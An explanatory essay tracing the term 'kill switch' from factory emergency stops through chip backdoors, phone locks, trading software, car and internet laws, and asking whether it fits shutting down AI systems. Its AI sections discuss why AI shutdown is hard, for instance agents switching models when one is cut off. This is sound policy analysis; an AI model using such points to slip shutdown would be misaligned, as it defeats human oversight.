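# The "kill switch" in technology policy: the history of the term and whether it fits switching off AI systems

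## What a kill switch is and what the comparison assumes

A kill switch is a control that stops a machine at once in an emergency. Engineers call it an emergency stop, or E-stop. Examples include the red button on a lathe, the cord along a conveyor belt and the button at the foot of an escalator. The name has since spread to ways of disabling things from a distance, such as locking a stolen phone. In politics, it is often a hostile name for a power to turn off something people depend on. Critics have used it that way about the internet (in an American dispute that began in 2010), about computer chips and, in 2026, about AI models.

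Supporters also use the term. In September 2026 Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, reported that members of both parties in the US Congress had introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had raised the idea of mandatory kill switches for AI systems. Whether the name fits depends a good deal on what the original control does, which is more specific than a big red button suggests.

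### The emergency stop

Most machines have an ordinary stop control as well as an emergency one. Northern Ireland's rule on *Stop controls* requires employers to provide a control that safely brings work equipment to a safe condition and, where necessary for safety, switches off the energy after the equipment has stopped. In Britain, *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* also require an emergency stop, which must be readily accessible and take priority over the ordinary control. An employer can omit the emergency stop if the hazards are mild enough and the ordinary control stops the machine soon enough.

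In an ordinary shutdown, a machine finishes the cut, draws back the tool, lets the spindle run down and then switches off. An emergency stop interrupts the work at whatever point it has reached. That can snap a tool, spoil the workpiece or strain a gearbox, and designers accept this because a crushed hand is worse. Such damage is only a side effect, though, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, lists averting damage to machinery and to work in progress among the aims, along with averting hazards to people.

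The same standard requires that a single human action trigger the stop, and that the person deciding whether to press the button not have to consider what will happen next. The second requirement matters most for the comparison with AI. Someone who sees a colleague's sleeve going into a pair of rollers has perhaps a second to act, may be panicking, and may never have operated the machine. The designer therefore works out the effects of a stop beforehand, so that this person doesn't have to think about whether pressing the button could make things worse.

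The control's physical design follows from this. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists the forms it can take: a palm button, a wire or rope, a bar, a handle, or an uncovered foot pedal. South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport's *Safety Alert Emergency stops* calls for a red control that is within immediate reach of each operator and that a fault in the electrical circuit cannot disable.

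People who borrow the idea of an emergency stop tend to leave out two further ISO rules. First, the stop overrides every other operation of the machine, but it must not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. Second, it is a backup, so a manufacturer may not fit one in place of guards and other safeguards.

### Stop categories

"Stop" and "cut the power" are different things, and the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, separates them. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a page from a maker of industrial sensors, sets out the three categories as they appear in the European edition:

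- Category 0 cuts the power to the drives immediately, and the machine comes to rest without further control.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a safe state under control and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 stops the machine under control and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1. JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*, part of a motor manual that reproduces this rule, adds that the choice between them depends on a risk assessment of the particular machine. Category 2 is not allowed because a motor that still has power could move again.

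Under category 0, a saw's motor loses power immediately and, as the equipment maker Eaton describes it, comes to a stop in an uncontrolled manner. That is probably fine for a light blade or one with a mechanical brake. But a heavy blade can keep spinning for a long time, and if only the motor can slow it quickly, cutting the power immediately removes the brake. Category 1 would then be safer because the motor brakes the blade before losing power.

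If a hoist is holding an engine block above the shop floor and only the motor supports the load, cutting the power drops it, possibly onto the person who needed the emergency stop. The EU's Machinery Regulation forbids this design by requiring that loads not fall freely and unexpectedly, even if the power supply fails completely. A manufacturer can meet this requirement with a brake that springs shut when the power goes, or with a category 1 stop that halts the load, sets the brake and only then cuts the power. ISO notes a smaller case of the same problem in magnetic chucks, which grip a workpiece by magnetism and may have to stay on throughout an emergency stop to keep it from coming loose.

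So even on a factory floor, an engineer has to work out what "off" means for each machine, and sometimes that includes leaving part of it on.

### The dead man's switch

Somebody has to trigger an emergency stop, while a dead man's switch stops the machine when the operator no longer acts. The classic form is a handle that the driver of an electric train has to keep holding.

Steinbok (2011), in *dead man's switch*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, discussed an early use of "dead man's handle" that the word researcher Garson O'Toole had found in *The Electrical World and Engineer* of 15 February 1902. The journal described W. B. Potter's new patent for a railway controller, "sometimes-known" as the dead man's handle. The motorman had to keep his hand on it whenever the motors were driving the train, and if he dropped dead the train would stop by itself. When Steinbok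 wrote, the earliest example in the *Oxford English Dictionary* was from 1908, and the form with "switch" also appeared that year.

The two devices fail in opposite ways. An emergency stop is useless if nobody reaches it. A dead man's switch is useless if something holds it down, as happened in 2003 near Waterfall, south of Sydney, where a train driver died of a heart attack and his body kept the pedal pressed. (Many trains therefore also require the driver to answer a signal at intervals.)

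A machine with an emergency stop also runs by default until someone stops it, while one with a dead man's switch runs only as long as someone keeps the switch engaged. Some proposals that people call AI kill switches are dead man's switches. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-center chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop working if none came. The chips would then shut down if the authorities withheld the message or the connection broke.

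### The origin of "kill switch"

"Kill switch" has no comparably firm first date. Dictionary.com's entry for *kill switch* dates the first record to 1950–60 but gives no quotation to show who used the term or what it referred to. The entry covers two senses, a mechanism that shuts a machine down immediately and a command that remotely locks, disables or wipes an electronic device. A use from the 1950s presumably belongs to the machine sense, since phones that could be wiped remotely did not yet exist.

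First-use dates are weak evidence. Merriam-Webster's *Time Traveler*, which sorts words by the year of their first known use, warns that each date is only that of the earliest record the editors could find, and that it may not belong to the oldest sense. Mechanics could easily have been saying "kill switch" for years before anyone printed it. The standards are little help, because they use the term "emergency stop".

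### Five questions for any supposed kill switch

The term "kill switch" now covers buttons, software commands and legal powers, so it helps to ask the same questions about each. The five questions below cover the points on which so-called kill switches differ most, and do not come from any standard or statute.

| Question | Emergency stop on a factory machine | Dead man's handle on a train |
| --- | --- | --- |
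| Who holds it? | Anyone within reach, including a bystander | The driver |
| What triggers it? | One deliberate human action | The driver letting go |
| What does it reach? | A section of machinery that the designer fixed in advance | That train |
| How fast does it act? | At once, or after a short controlled stop | Power goes at once; the train still needs distance to brake |
| What state does it leave behind? | At rest, with no restart until somebody resets the control | At rest, with the brakes on |

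ISO uses the term "span of control" for what an emergency stop reaches. Its standard requires the stop to hold until a person resets it by hand. The reset must not itself start the machine, so somebody has to decide separately to run it again.

### What the comparison assumes

Calling something a kill switch for AI carries over several features of the factory that AI may lack.

The most obvious assumption is that there is one machine with one control. "In a factory, it's one big switch," Nitzberg told Hall, but in AI the idea is "more of an aspiration than a reality". Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, told Hall that shutting a system down locally is probably trivial, since somebody can unplug a cable, but that doing so worldwide is close to impossible. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) explains that AI systems run across many data centers around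 the world, and that those centers have backup systems designed to keep work going through an outage.

It is also unclear what counts as the machine when the switch is meant for an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself. An agent consists of the model plus a layer of ordinary software that the industry calls a harness. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen compares the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and script. If one company cuts off its model, the harness can switch to another company's. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That seems unnecessary for an agent that relies on a handful of commercial models, because those companies could all refuse it service. It also seems not to be enough for an agent whose model runs on the same computer as its harness, which could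 keep computing without the internet. But he is right that stopping a model is different from stopping an agent.

The comparison also assumes a known safe state. A lathe is safe when it stands still, but stopping an AI system that hospitals and public offices rely on does harm of its own. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, pointed out in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that the more daily life runs on AI, the more legitimate work stops when somebody cuts the computing power. The person deciding whether to cut it would have to weigh the consequences, which a factory worker does not have to do under ISO's rule. Nitzberg expects that people would have to decide before they had all the information.

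This problem looks at least partly fixable. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that the controls depend on companies deciding in advance how they will respond, and he described a kill switch as a set of actions that stop, isolate or "safely degrade" a system. Deciding this in advance is close to an engineer's choice between category 0 and category 1. A hospital with a tested fallback could lose its AI system with much less harm than one without, so it would be easier to decide to press the switch.

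The comparison also assumes that whoever controls the switch has reason to use it. A worker who hits an emergency stop protects themselves or somebody nearby and loses little. An AI company that shuts down its own product loses revenue and falls behind its competitors, and Vermeer doubts that companies have the incentive to use a kill switch even where building one is trivial. Giving the control to a government changes the incentives but doesn't necessarily fix them, since officials can have reasons for turning a service off that are unrelated to safety. Most hostile uses of the term are based on that worry.

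### Weights, inference, and hosted and open-weight models

What anyone can switch off depends on where the model is. A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer sets the weights through training, a long computation that adjusts them until the model's outputs are good enough. Running the finished model to produce an answer is called inference, and it takes chips and electricity every time.

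Cutting the power to the servers stops the model running on them. The weights stay on the disk, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can start the model again. Deleting the weights prevents this only if no other copy exists.

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls or rents, and users reach it over the internet without holding the weights. The developer can cut off one customer or all of them, and a cloud company that rents out the servers can usually shut the model down too. The factory comparison fits this case best. NDTV cites Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, who considers an emergency shutdown theoretically and practically possible where a centralized system is entirely under its operator's control, but much harder once AI programs have permission to act on other machines.

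The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and other people run their own copies. The developer can turn off any hosted version it offers, but has no control over copies on other people's computers.

### Review, licensing, recall and remote disabling

People apply the name "kill switch" to several different government acts, and four of them are easy to confuse.

In a review, officials examine a product, usually before its release. The law determines whether they can also block the product or only report on it. Licensing means that nobody may begin or continue an activity without official permission. For example, a company cannot sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it. A compulsory review with the power to block a product is much the same as licensing. If officials are slow, a company must wait under licensing but can go ahead under a review without the power to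 block.

In a recall, the manufacturer asks for products back from the people who have them, or repairs them, either voluntarily or under an order. The owner of a recalled car can still drive it until taking it in. Remote disabling makes the product stop working, wherever it is and whether or not the user agrees. It is the closest of the four acts to a kill switch. But a factory kill switch is easy to trust because the person who controls it is standing next to the danger, which is not the case with remote disabling.

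For AI, some of these distinctions depend on whether the developer has released the model's weights. Recalling a hosted model and disabling it remotely are nearly the same act, because withdrawing the service stops the model for every user at once. (If the developer does this under a government order, the government has the legal power while the developer still holds the control.) Recalling an open-weight model might remove the official download page but leave every existing copy running, and nobody could disable those copies remotely unless the hardware or software around them allowed it. Review and licensing therefore matter more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, since an official decision made after publication can no longer reach every copy.

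## 1993 to 2021: switches in chips, phones, trading software and cars

A worker who hits an emergency stop can see both the control and the machine. Once ordinary products contained chips and network connections, a company or a government could operate the control remotely, sometimes without the owner knowing it existed. However, one well-known early dispute over government access to private devices was about eavesdropping, and the device involved could not have been used to turn anything off.

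### The Clipper Chip

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper Chip, a microcircuit that government engineers had designed to scramble phone calls. Customers would buy it inside a device that attached to an ordinary telephone. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) called the program voluntary and explained how police could still listen. Each chip had its own key, split into two parts that separate organizations would store. To unscramble a tapped call, police would show both organizations their legal authorization, normally a court order, and collect the two parts.

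The White House promised that the two organizations would be independent. In February 1994 the Attorney General, Janet Reno, chose the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury Department, according to the privacy group EPIC. Both belong to the executive branch, so the split probably protected callers less than the promise suggested. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the security researcher Matt Blaze showed that year that the chip had a serious flaw, and the proposal was dead by 1996.

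Clipper was a backdoor, a deliberately built way around a system's normal protections, though the government had announced it publicly and buyers would have known about it. It was not a kill switch, because an official with both parts of a key could decode a call but could not end it, lock the phone or disable the chip. The two also affect the owner in nearly opposite ways, since a wiretap works best when nobody notices it, while a dead phone is obvious at once. These differences limit what critics of AI kill switches can prove by citing Clipper.

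### Suspected switches in military chips

Fifteen years later, the US military was worrying about switches that it might have bought without knowing.

In September 2007 Israeli jets bombed a suspected nuclear site in Syria, and a supposedly advanced Syrian radar gave no warning. *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (Adee, 2008), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, described a theory popular with bloggers, who speculated that somebody had built a backdoor into the radar's ordinary commercial processors and then sent a code that temporarily disabled the radar.

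Adee's other story came from an American defense contractor who insisted on anonymity. The contractor claimed that a European chip maker had recently built a remote kill switch into its processors, and that French defense companies had used those processors in equipment so that France could disable it if an enemy captured it. The magazine could not confirm this.

In the Syrian story, an enemy controls the switch without the owner's knowledge, while in the French story the original owner asked for it and only someone who captured the equipment would not know about it. The Pentagon was interested in both kinds. In *Kill Switches and Remote Control* (2008), which is about remote control in general, the security expert Bruce Schneier noted that the Pentagon wanted a kill switch on airplanes but worried that enemies might put them in its equipment.

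The worry was reasonable even if both stories were false. Much chip manufacturing had moved abroad, and a single F-35 fighter contained from several hundred to more than a thousand chips, by the estimates Adee collected. Dean Collins of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pointed out in Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008) that a saboteur could do a lot with 1,000 extra transistors, and that probably nobody would notice them in a chip with a billion. Ordinary tests were little help because they check that a chip works as intended, and a hidden circuit may not interfere with that until it receives a signal.

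DARPA therefore started a three-year program to find ways of detecting such circuits. In an early round, it gave three contractors chips containing malicious circuitry and asked them to find as much of it as they could. The exercise was useful, but it's easier to find sabotage you know is there than to certify that a chip has none.

There was still very little evidence that anyone had used such a switch. In *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level*, Schneier quotes a later research paper saying that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan, meaning a hidden malicious circuit, in practice. Retelling seems to have made the Syrian story sound better supported than it was. Adee credited it to bloggers, but a 2009 New York Times article, copied to the Cryptography mailing list, said IEEE Spectrum had cited a European industry source for it. The article may have combined Adee's two stories.

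A lack of discoveries isn't very reassuring either. Experts hesitated to estimate how many such switches exist because no test can reliably expose a subtle one, according to *Kill switches*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology. So a buyer can't rule out a hidden switch, and a manufacturer can't easily disprove an accusation. The same difficulty arose in 2025, when China questioned Nvidia about its AI chips.

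### Apps and e-books

Makers of consumer devices were also known to be acquiring remote control over them. One example in Schneier's 2008 essay was OnStar, General Motors' in-car service, which would soon let the police shut off a car's engine remotely.

In August 2008 Jonathan Zdziarski, an iPhone developer, reported finding an Apple web address in the phone's software that seemed to hold a list of banned apps. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, then confirmed to the Wall Street Journal that Apple could remove an app from people's phones. The press called this ability a kill switch, but Jobs called it a lever. He hoped Apple would never have to pull it, but argued that it would be irresponsible not to have one in case a malicious program got past Apple's checks.

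Only Apple held this control, and most owners learned about it from the news. Jobs had a decent justification for it. If an app is stealing data from a million phones, Apple can stop it much faster than a million owners can, and the rest of each phone keeps working. But Apple can also use the same control against an app it merely dislikes.

In July 2009 Amazon used such a power when there was no emergency. It deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles, its e-book readers, because the company that had put those editions on sale did not have the American rights. Amazon refunded the price but gave no warning, although its terms gave customers the right to keep a permanent copy. Justin Gawronski, a high-school student in Michigan, still had his notes on *1984* but lost the text they referred to.

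Amazon could have compensated the rights holder and left the books on customers' Kindles. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, apologized and called the deletion stupid. Amazon kept the ability to delete books remotely, but to settle a lawsuit that Gawronski had joined, it agreed to use it on American customers' Kindles only in circumstances such as a refund, a court order or harmful code.

### Phone anti-theft laws

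When a phone is stolen, the person who wants to switch it off is usually its owner. A locked phone sells for little, so thieves have less reason to steal any phone if most phones can be locked. Police chiefs and prosecutors campaigned for the feature for this reason, and they called it a "kill switch".

Minnesota's law, signed in May 2014, is short. A smartphone made from July 2015 onward and sold in the state must come with an anti-theft function or be able to download one, at no cost to the buyer. California's law followed in August and covers phones made from the same date, but is much more specific:

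- Once the command reaches the phone, calls, texts, apps and internet browsing must stop working for anyone except an authorized user.
- The lock must survive a hard reset, which returns a phone to its factory settings.
- The owner must be able to reverse it after getting the phone back.
- The phone must prompt the owner to turn the function on during setup, although the owner can decline.

A company that knowingly sells a phone without the function faces a penalty of $500 to $2,500 for each one.

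The California law also lets a locked phone keep the ability to call 911 and receive emergency alerts, much as a magnetic chuck may have to keep its grip during an emergency stop. A government agency that wants to use the switch to cut off somebody's service must follow a separate California law that generally requires a court order. In practice, the command also passes through the servers of a company such as Apple or Google, so the phone's owner decides when to use the switch but depends on that company to make it work.

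Consumer Reports estimated from its national surveys that the number of phones stolen in the United States fell by about a third, from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014. Officials reported that iPhone thefts fell by 40 percent in San Francisco and 25 percent in New York in the year after Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013.

The state laws could not have caused these falls by changing phones, because neither applied to any phone until July 2015. Apple's lock is a more likely cause, but robbery of all kinds was falling in the United States at the time, and comparing totals before and after can't separate the lock's effect from that wider decline. It's also unclear how much the laws added later, because the main manufacturers and carriers had promised in April 2014, before either law passed, to offer a free anti-theft tool on phones made from July 2015. They may have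 promised this because legislation was coming, in which case the legislators deserve some of the credit.

### Trading software

On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that routed its orders but missed the eighth. On that server, a signal meant for the new code activated an old function that Knight no longer used, and the server kept sending orders without recording that the customers' orders had already been filled. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, found that Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

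Knight's staff had no procedure for an incident like this, so they tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers malfunction too. An emergency stop is supposed to spare people from having to make this kind of decision.

Since January 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have what the regulation calls "kill functionality". A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it connects to. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

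The term "kill switch" fits trading software well. An exchange records each open order and the firm responsible for it, so everything the switch has to cancel is on a list. The result is also easy to describe, because a firm with no open orders cannot buy or sell anything more through them, while other firms keep trading. The firm that holds the switch is also the one losing money, so it has a strong reason to use it.

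The switch doesn't reverse completed trades, so a firm that used it late would still own whatever its software had bought. Knight ended up with several billion dollars' worth of positions it did not want. Cancelling orders also doesn't stop a faulty program from sending new ones. Knight's orders were turning into trades so quickly that cancelling the open ones would probably have saved little unless somebody also stopped the servers.

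### The accidental switch in WannaCry

WannaCry was a malicious program that encrypted the files on a computer and demanded payment to unlock them. It spread by itself from 12 May 2017, reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across Britain. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that each copy tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered. He registered it for about ten dollars, hoping to track the infection. Any copy that got an answer from the address shut itself down before encrypting anything, so Hutchins had unknowingly stopped most of the outbreak.

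The programmers probably did not intend to give anyone this power. According to Hutchins, researchers often study malware in a closed test environment where every web address appears to respond, and the check was a clumsy way to detect such an environment and quit.

This was roughly a dead man's switch in reverse, since WannaCry stayed harmless only while Hutchins's address kept responding. Attackers soon tried to knock the address offline. The switch also couldn't recover files that were already encrypted or protect computers on networks that blocked the address. Anyone with a copy of the program could remove the check, and versions without it appeared within days.

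### The US law on impaired-driving technology

In November 2021 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require technology in new cars that stops drunk people from driving them. Critics soon called this a kill switch, and by 2026 the name had appeared in amendments and in the title of a bill.

The provision is section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, quotes the Act's definition of the technology. It must monitor how a person drives to identify possible impairment, detect a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit, or do both. It must do so passively, which the agency takes to mean without any action from the people in the car. If it detects impairment, it must be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation".

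In the Daily Caller's *Biden’s ‘Infrastructure’ Bill Contains Backdoor ‘Kill Switch’ For Cars*, the former congressman Bob Barr used an early version of the hostile name, describing the device as amounting to a "vehicle kill switch". Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *Hageman Fights Law That Mandates Government-Controlled 'Kill Switch' In All Cars* went further by describing the switch in its headline as controlled by the government. The Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (2026) also went further, claiming that the law gives the government the power to disable cars remotely.

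The definition mentions no remote command and gives no official a role in deciding whether a particular car may move. The car's own sensors would determine that, and only for that car. Even The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), a column hostile to the mandate, concedes that the law creates no button with which the police or the federal government could shut down everyone's cars. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* rejects the name. An engineer would probably call the device an interlock, a control that keeps a machine from running unless some condition holds. OnStar's remote shutoff was much closer to what the critics describe.

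Barr's weaker claim is harder to dismiss, because a car prevented from starting has been disabled as far as its driver is concerned, and the driver has no say in it. The definition also doesn't prohibit manufacturers from adding a remote connection, so anyone worried about that has a reason to ask that the final rule prohibit it.

The bigger problem is that the sensors don't work well enough. NHTSA knew of no product that could detect alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. It warned that even 99.9 percent accuracy could mean millions to tens of millions of errors a year, but doesn't show how it got that range. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, so a system that wrongly flagged one sober trip in a thousand would produce about 227 million false alarms. The report also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. On those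 simple assumptions, most of the drivers stopped would be sober, although the sober share would be lower with NHTSA's range.

What a car should do after detecting a drunk driver depends on whether the car is moving. Before a trip, keeping the car from moving is probably effective and leaves it parked. Once the car is on the road, the agency warned that stopping it in its lane could have serious unintended consequences. This is again the engineer's problem of the safe state, which the law leaves the agency to solve.

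Supporters think the benefits justify the trouble. Crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, about 30 percent of all US road deaths. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) cites an insurance-industry estimate that the law would save more than 10,000 lives a year once fully implemented. That presumably requires working technology in nearly every car on the road, and replacing older cars takes many years.

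Congress has repeatedly debated the provision but has not repealed it. In November 2023 the House voted 229 to 201 against an amendment to withhold funding. By January 2024 a repeal bill, the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, was before the House. Congressman Michael McCaul, one of its sponsors, announced his support that month in *McCaul Sponsors Bill to Repeal Democrats’ Kill Switch in Cars Mandate* (2024). On 22 January 2026 the House rejected another funding ban by 268 votes to 164. The Congressional Record (2026) describes that amendment as covering any requirement that supports "kill switch" technology in vehicles, so the critics' term had entered the official record by then.

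Opponents did better in committee, where the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 in June 2026 to stop funding the implementation, as Breitbart News' *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision* reported. MADD complained that under the amendment the transportation secretary "may study" the technology instead. The committee then approved the whole spending bill by 34 to 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026), but a committee vote does not change the law.

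The statute set a deadline of November 2024 for the final rule, with a possible extension of up to three years. As of late October 2026, the agency still had not formally proposed a rule, according to The Blaze. Section 24220 does not require any car to have the technology until a final rule takes effect.

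## 2010 to 2020: the internet kill switch

Critics said that a 2010 cybersecurity bill contained a kill switch, more than a decade before they said the same of the law on impaired driving. Joe Lieberman, an independent who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act (S. 3480) on 10 June 2010 with the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrat Tom Carper. Lieberman (2010), in *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*, warned that intruders had probed the networks controlling the electric grid and might be able to black out the country "at the press of a button from across an ocean". His critics were more worried that the bill would let the president shut down the internet.

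### What the bill allowed

Most of the U.S. Senate's *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010) was about federal offices, hiring and security standards, but the dispute was over section 249, on emergencies. The published text includes both the sponsors' original version of that section and the committee's amended version.

In both versions, the president could declare a national cyber emergency and had to specify the systems it covered. The director of a new cybersecurity center in the Department of Homeland Security would then order the owners of those systems to take certain measures, and they had to comply immediately. An owner could propose a different measure but had to obey the original order until the director approved the alternative.

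The power covered only systems whose disruption would cause a national or regional catastrophe. According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the bill, *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010), the department interpreted that phrase to mean some combination of more than 2,500 prompt deaths, more than $25 billion in economic damage in the first year, evacuations lasting over a month, and severe harm to national security. A large internet provider's core equipment might meet that threshold, while a newspaper's website would fall far short of it.

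The president had to notify Congress before the director imposed any measures, or as soon as possible afterwards if advance notice was impossible. Measures expired after 30 days. The June version let the president renew them for 30 days at a time, any number of times. The amended version required Congress to approve any measure lasting more than 120 days, by the committee's count, although the wording could probably be read as allowing 150.

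Both versions required the least disruptive measures feasible. Beyond that, the June text set few explicit limits on what the director could order, apart from a ban on new surveillance and forced disclosure. The committee added a ban on taking control of a covered system. It also barred the director from restricting communications that merely passed through a covered system, unless nothing else would keep that system or the country's wider information infrastructure working. That exception matters for the critics' case because it allowed the government to cut off other people's traffic as a last resort, even under the improved bill.

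### Where the name came from

The name "internet kill switch" was older than the 2010 bill. eWeek's *Presidential Internet Kill Switch May Still Be Alive*, which appears to date from late 2009, used it for a bill that Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe had introduced that April. The name suited their bill better than the 2010 one because theirs would have explicitly let the government "order the disconnection" of certain networks or websites, according to *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (McCullagh, 2010).

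The technology site CNET published McCullagh's article on the day S. 3480 appeared. The article contains one of the earliest known uses of "kill switch" for the bill, though it's unclear who coined the term. The critics McCullagh quoted made the same complaint without using the term. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, worried about a power to shut down or limit traffic on private systems. Jim Harper of the libertarian Cato Institute compared the plan to an auto-immune reaction, in which the government would respond to trouble by attacking the country's own infrastructure. Two weeks later, *Cybersecurity Draft Would Narrow Contentious Provision on Internet Control* (Stark, 2010) reported that critics were calling the provision a "kill switch".

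Lieberman blamed bloggers, complaining of "alarmist traffic in the blogosphere" in his opening statement to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on 24 June (*S. 3480, The Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act*). This was a bit unfair, since the technology press had also used the term "kill switch" and he had caused some of the alarm himself.

Four days earlier he had told CNN that China's government could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed the same ability. Raw Story's *China has the power to shut down its Internet* (2010) reported that in the same interview he called the claim that the bill would let a president shut down free speech "total misinformation". He seems to have meant orders to block traffic from a hostile country or to patch a weak point. But China was a bad example, because it had restored internet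 access in Xinjiang only the month before, after cutting it off for about ten months following riots. Bruce Schneier, interviewed for The Scott Horton Show's *Bruce Schneier* (2010), called the comparison an odd justification because China does many things that Americans would be embarrassed to do.

### Section 706 and the sponsors' defense

The sponsors gave a better answer than the China comparison when they said the president already had a more drastic power. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities or put them under government control in wartime. *Myth vs. Reality* (2010), a Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs fact sheet that Lieberman and Collins issued the day before the committee voted, argued that S. 3480 would make a president far less likely to use that power.

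Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, made a similar case in an email to journalists. Dark Reading's *There's No (New) Internet Kill Switch* quoted the email, and Route Fifty's *President has had 'kill switch' for communications since 1934* (2010) printed almost the same words. Paller claimed the bill only authorized the kind of filtering internet providers do every day. The bill's text was much broader and let the director order whatever measures were necessary to keep a covered system running.

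"Since 1934" is also slightly wrong, because the original section let the president close radio stations, and Congress extended the power to telephone and telegraph lines in January 1942, shortly after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The radio power is easier to trigger, because it requires only a national emergency, not a threat of war. The table compares the amended bill with the power over wires, which the sponsors cited.

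| Question | Section 706, for wires | S. 3480, as amended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds it? | The president | The president declares the emergency; the director chooses the measures |
| What triggers it? | A proclamation of war or a threat of war | A current or imminent attempt to exploit a weakness and disrupt a covered system |
| What does it reach? | Any wire communication facility in the country | Named systems whose loss would be catastrophic, including power plants |
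| How fast does it act? | As soon as the president orders it, with no advance notice to Congress | Owners must comply immediately; Congress hears first if possible |
| What state does it leave behind? | Facilities closed or under government control, until as late as six months after the war or threat ends | Facilities in their owners' hands; measures lapse after 30 days unless renewed |

Legally, the bill would not have narrowed the president's power, although its sponsors claimed it would. CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications companies, pointed out that the bill did nothing to curb section 706 and concluded that the bill's emergency powers were "at best redundant".

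S. 3480 would still have added to the president's powers. According to the committee's report, section 706 might let a president shut down a network, but it didn't clearly allow a milder order, such as blocking one piece of malicious code, or apply to an electricity company. The bill would have filled both gaps, though its orders would usually have done less damage than those under section 706.

Lieberman called the new power a scalpel and the old one, section 706, a sledgehammer. I think this is a reasonable argument, because a president who had only section 706 might respond to a serious attack by doing nothing or by doing far too much. But presidents would probably use a more limited power more often, so the critics had reason to care about who would review each order, even if they accepted that the orders would be mild.

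It was also uncertain how far section 706 applied to the internet. The Department of Homeland Security told the committee that it was one of the authorities the president would rely on in a cyberattack, while Lieberman claimed only that it "arguably" allowed a shutdown, if one was technically feasible. The question was open enough for a later law-journal article to take it as its title, *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*

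The committee approved the bill unanimously on 24 June, after adding limits to the emergency powers, according to EPIC's *Cybersecurity Legislation Moves Forward in Congress* (2010). Critics had won much of what they wanted by calling the bill an "internet kill switch", though the name didn't describe it very well. S. 3480 created no single control and no power to turn off the whole internet, but it let officials order private companies to cut off traffic. The bill expired at the end of that Congress without a vote by the full Senate.

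### Egypt, January 2011

Protests against President Hosni Mubarak began on 25 January 2011. The government blocked Twitter and Facebook, and organizers called for bigger marches to follow Friday prayers on 28 January. Shortly after midnight that morning, nearly all of Egypt went offline.

The internet is made up of separate networks, and each one announces to its neighbors which addresses they can reach through it. These announcements are called routes. If a provider withdraws its routes, computers elsewhere have no path to its customers, even though the cables are intact and the machines are still running.

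Renesys, an American company that monitored internet routes, saw five large Egyptian providers withdraw their routes one after another. Telecom Egypt, the mostly state-owned incumbent, began at about 12:12 a.m., and the fifth company followed about 13 minutes later. About 3,500 routes disappeared. Renesys thought the gaps suggested phone calls to one company at a time, because an automatic system would have taken them all down together. The best-known use of an "internet kill switch" may therefore have consisted of officials giving orders to a handful of companies, without a switch.

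The government also ordered mobile operators to suspend service in selected areas. Vodafone said Egyptian law required it to comply. Mobile calls returned the next day, but most of the internet stayed off. One smaller provider, Noor, whose customers included the stock exchange, remained online until 31 January. The providers restored their routes around midday on 2 February, after just over five days.

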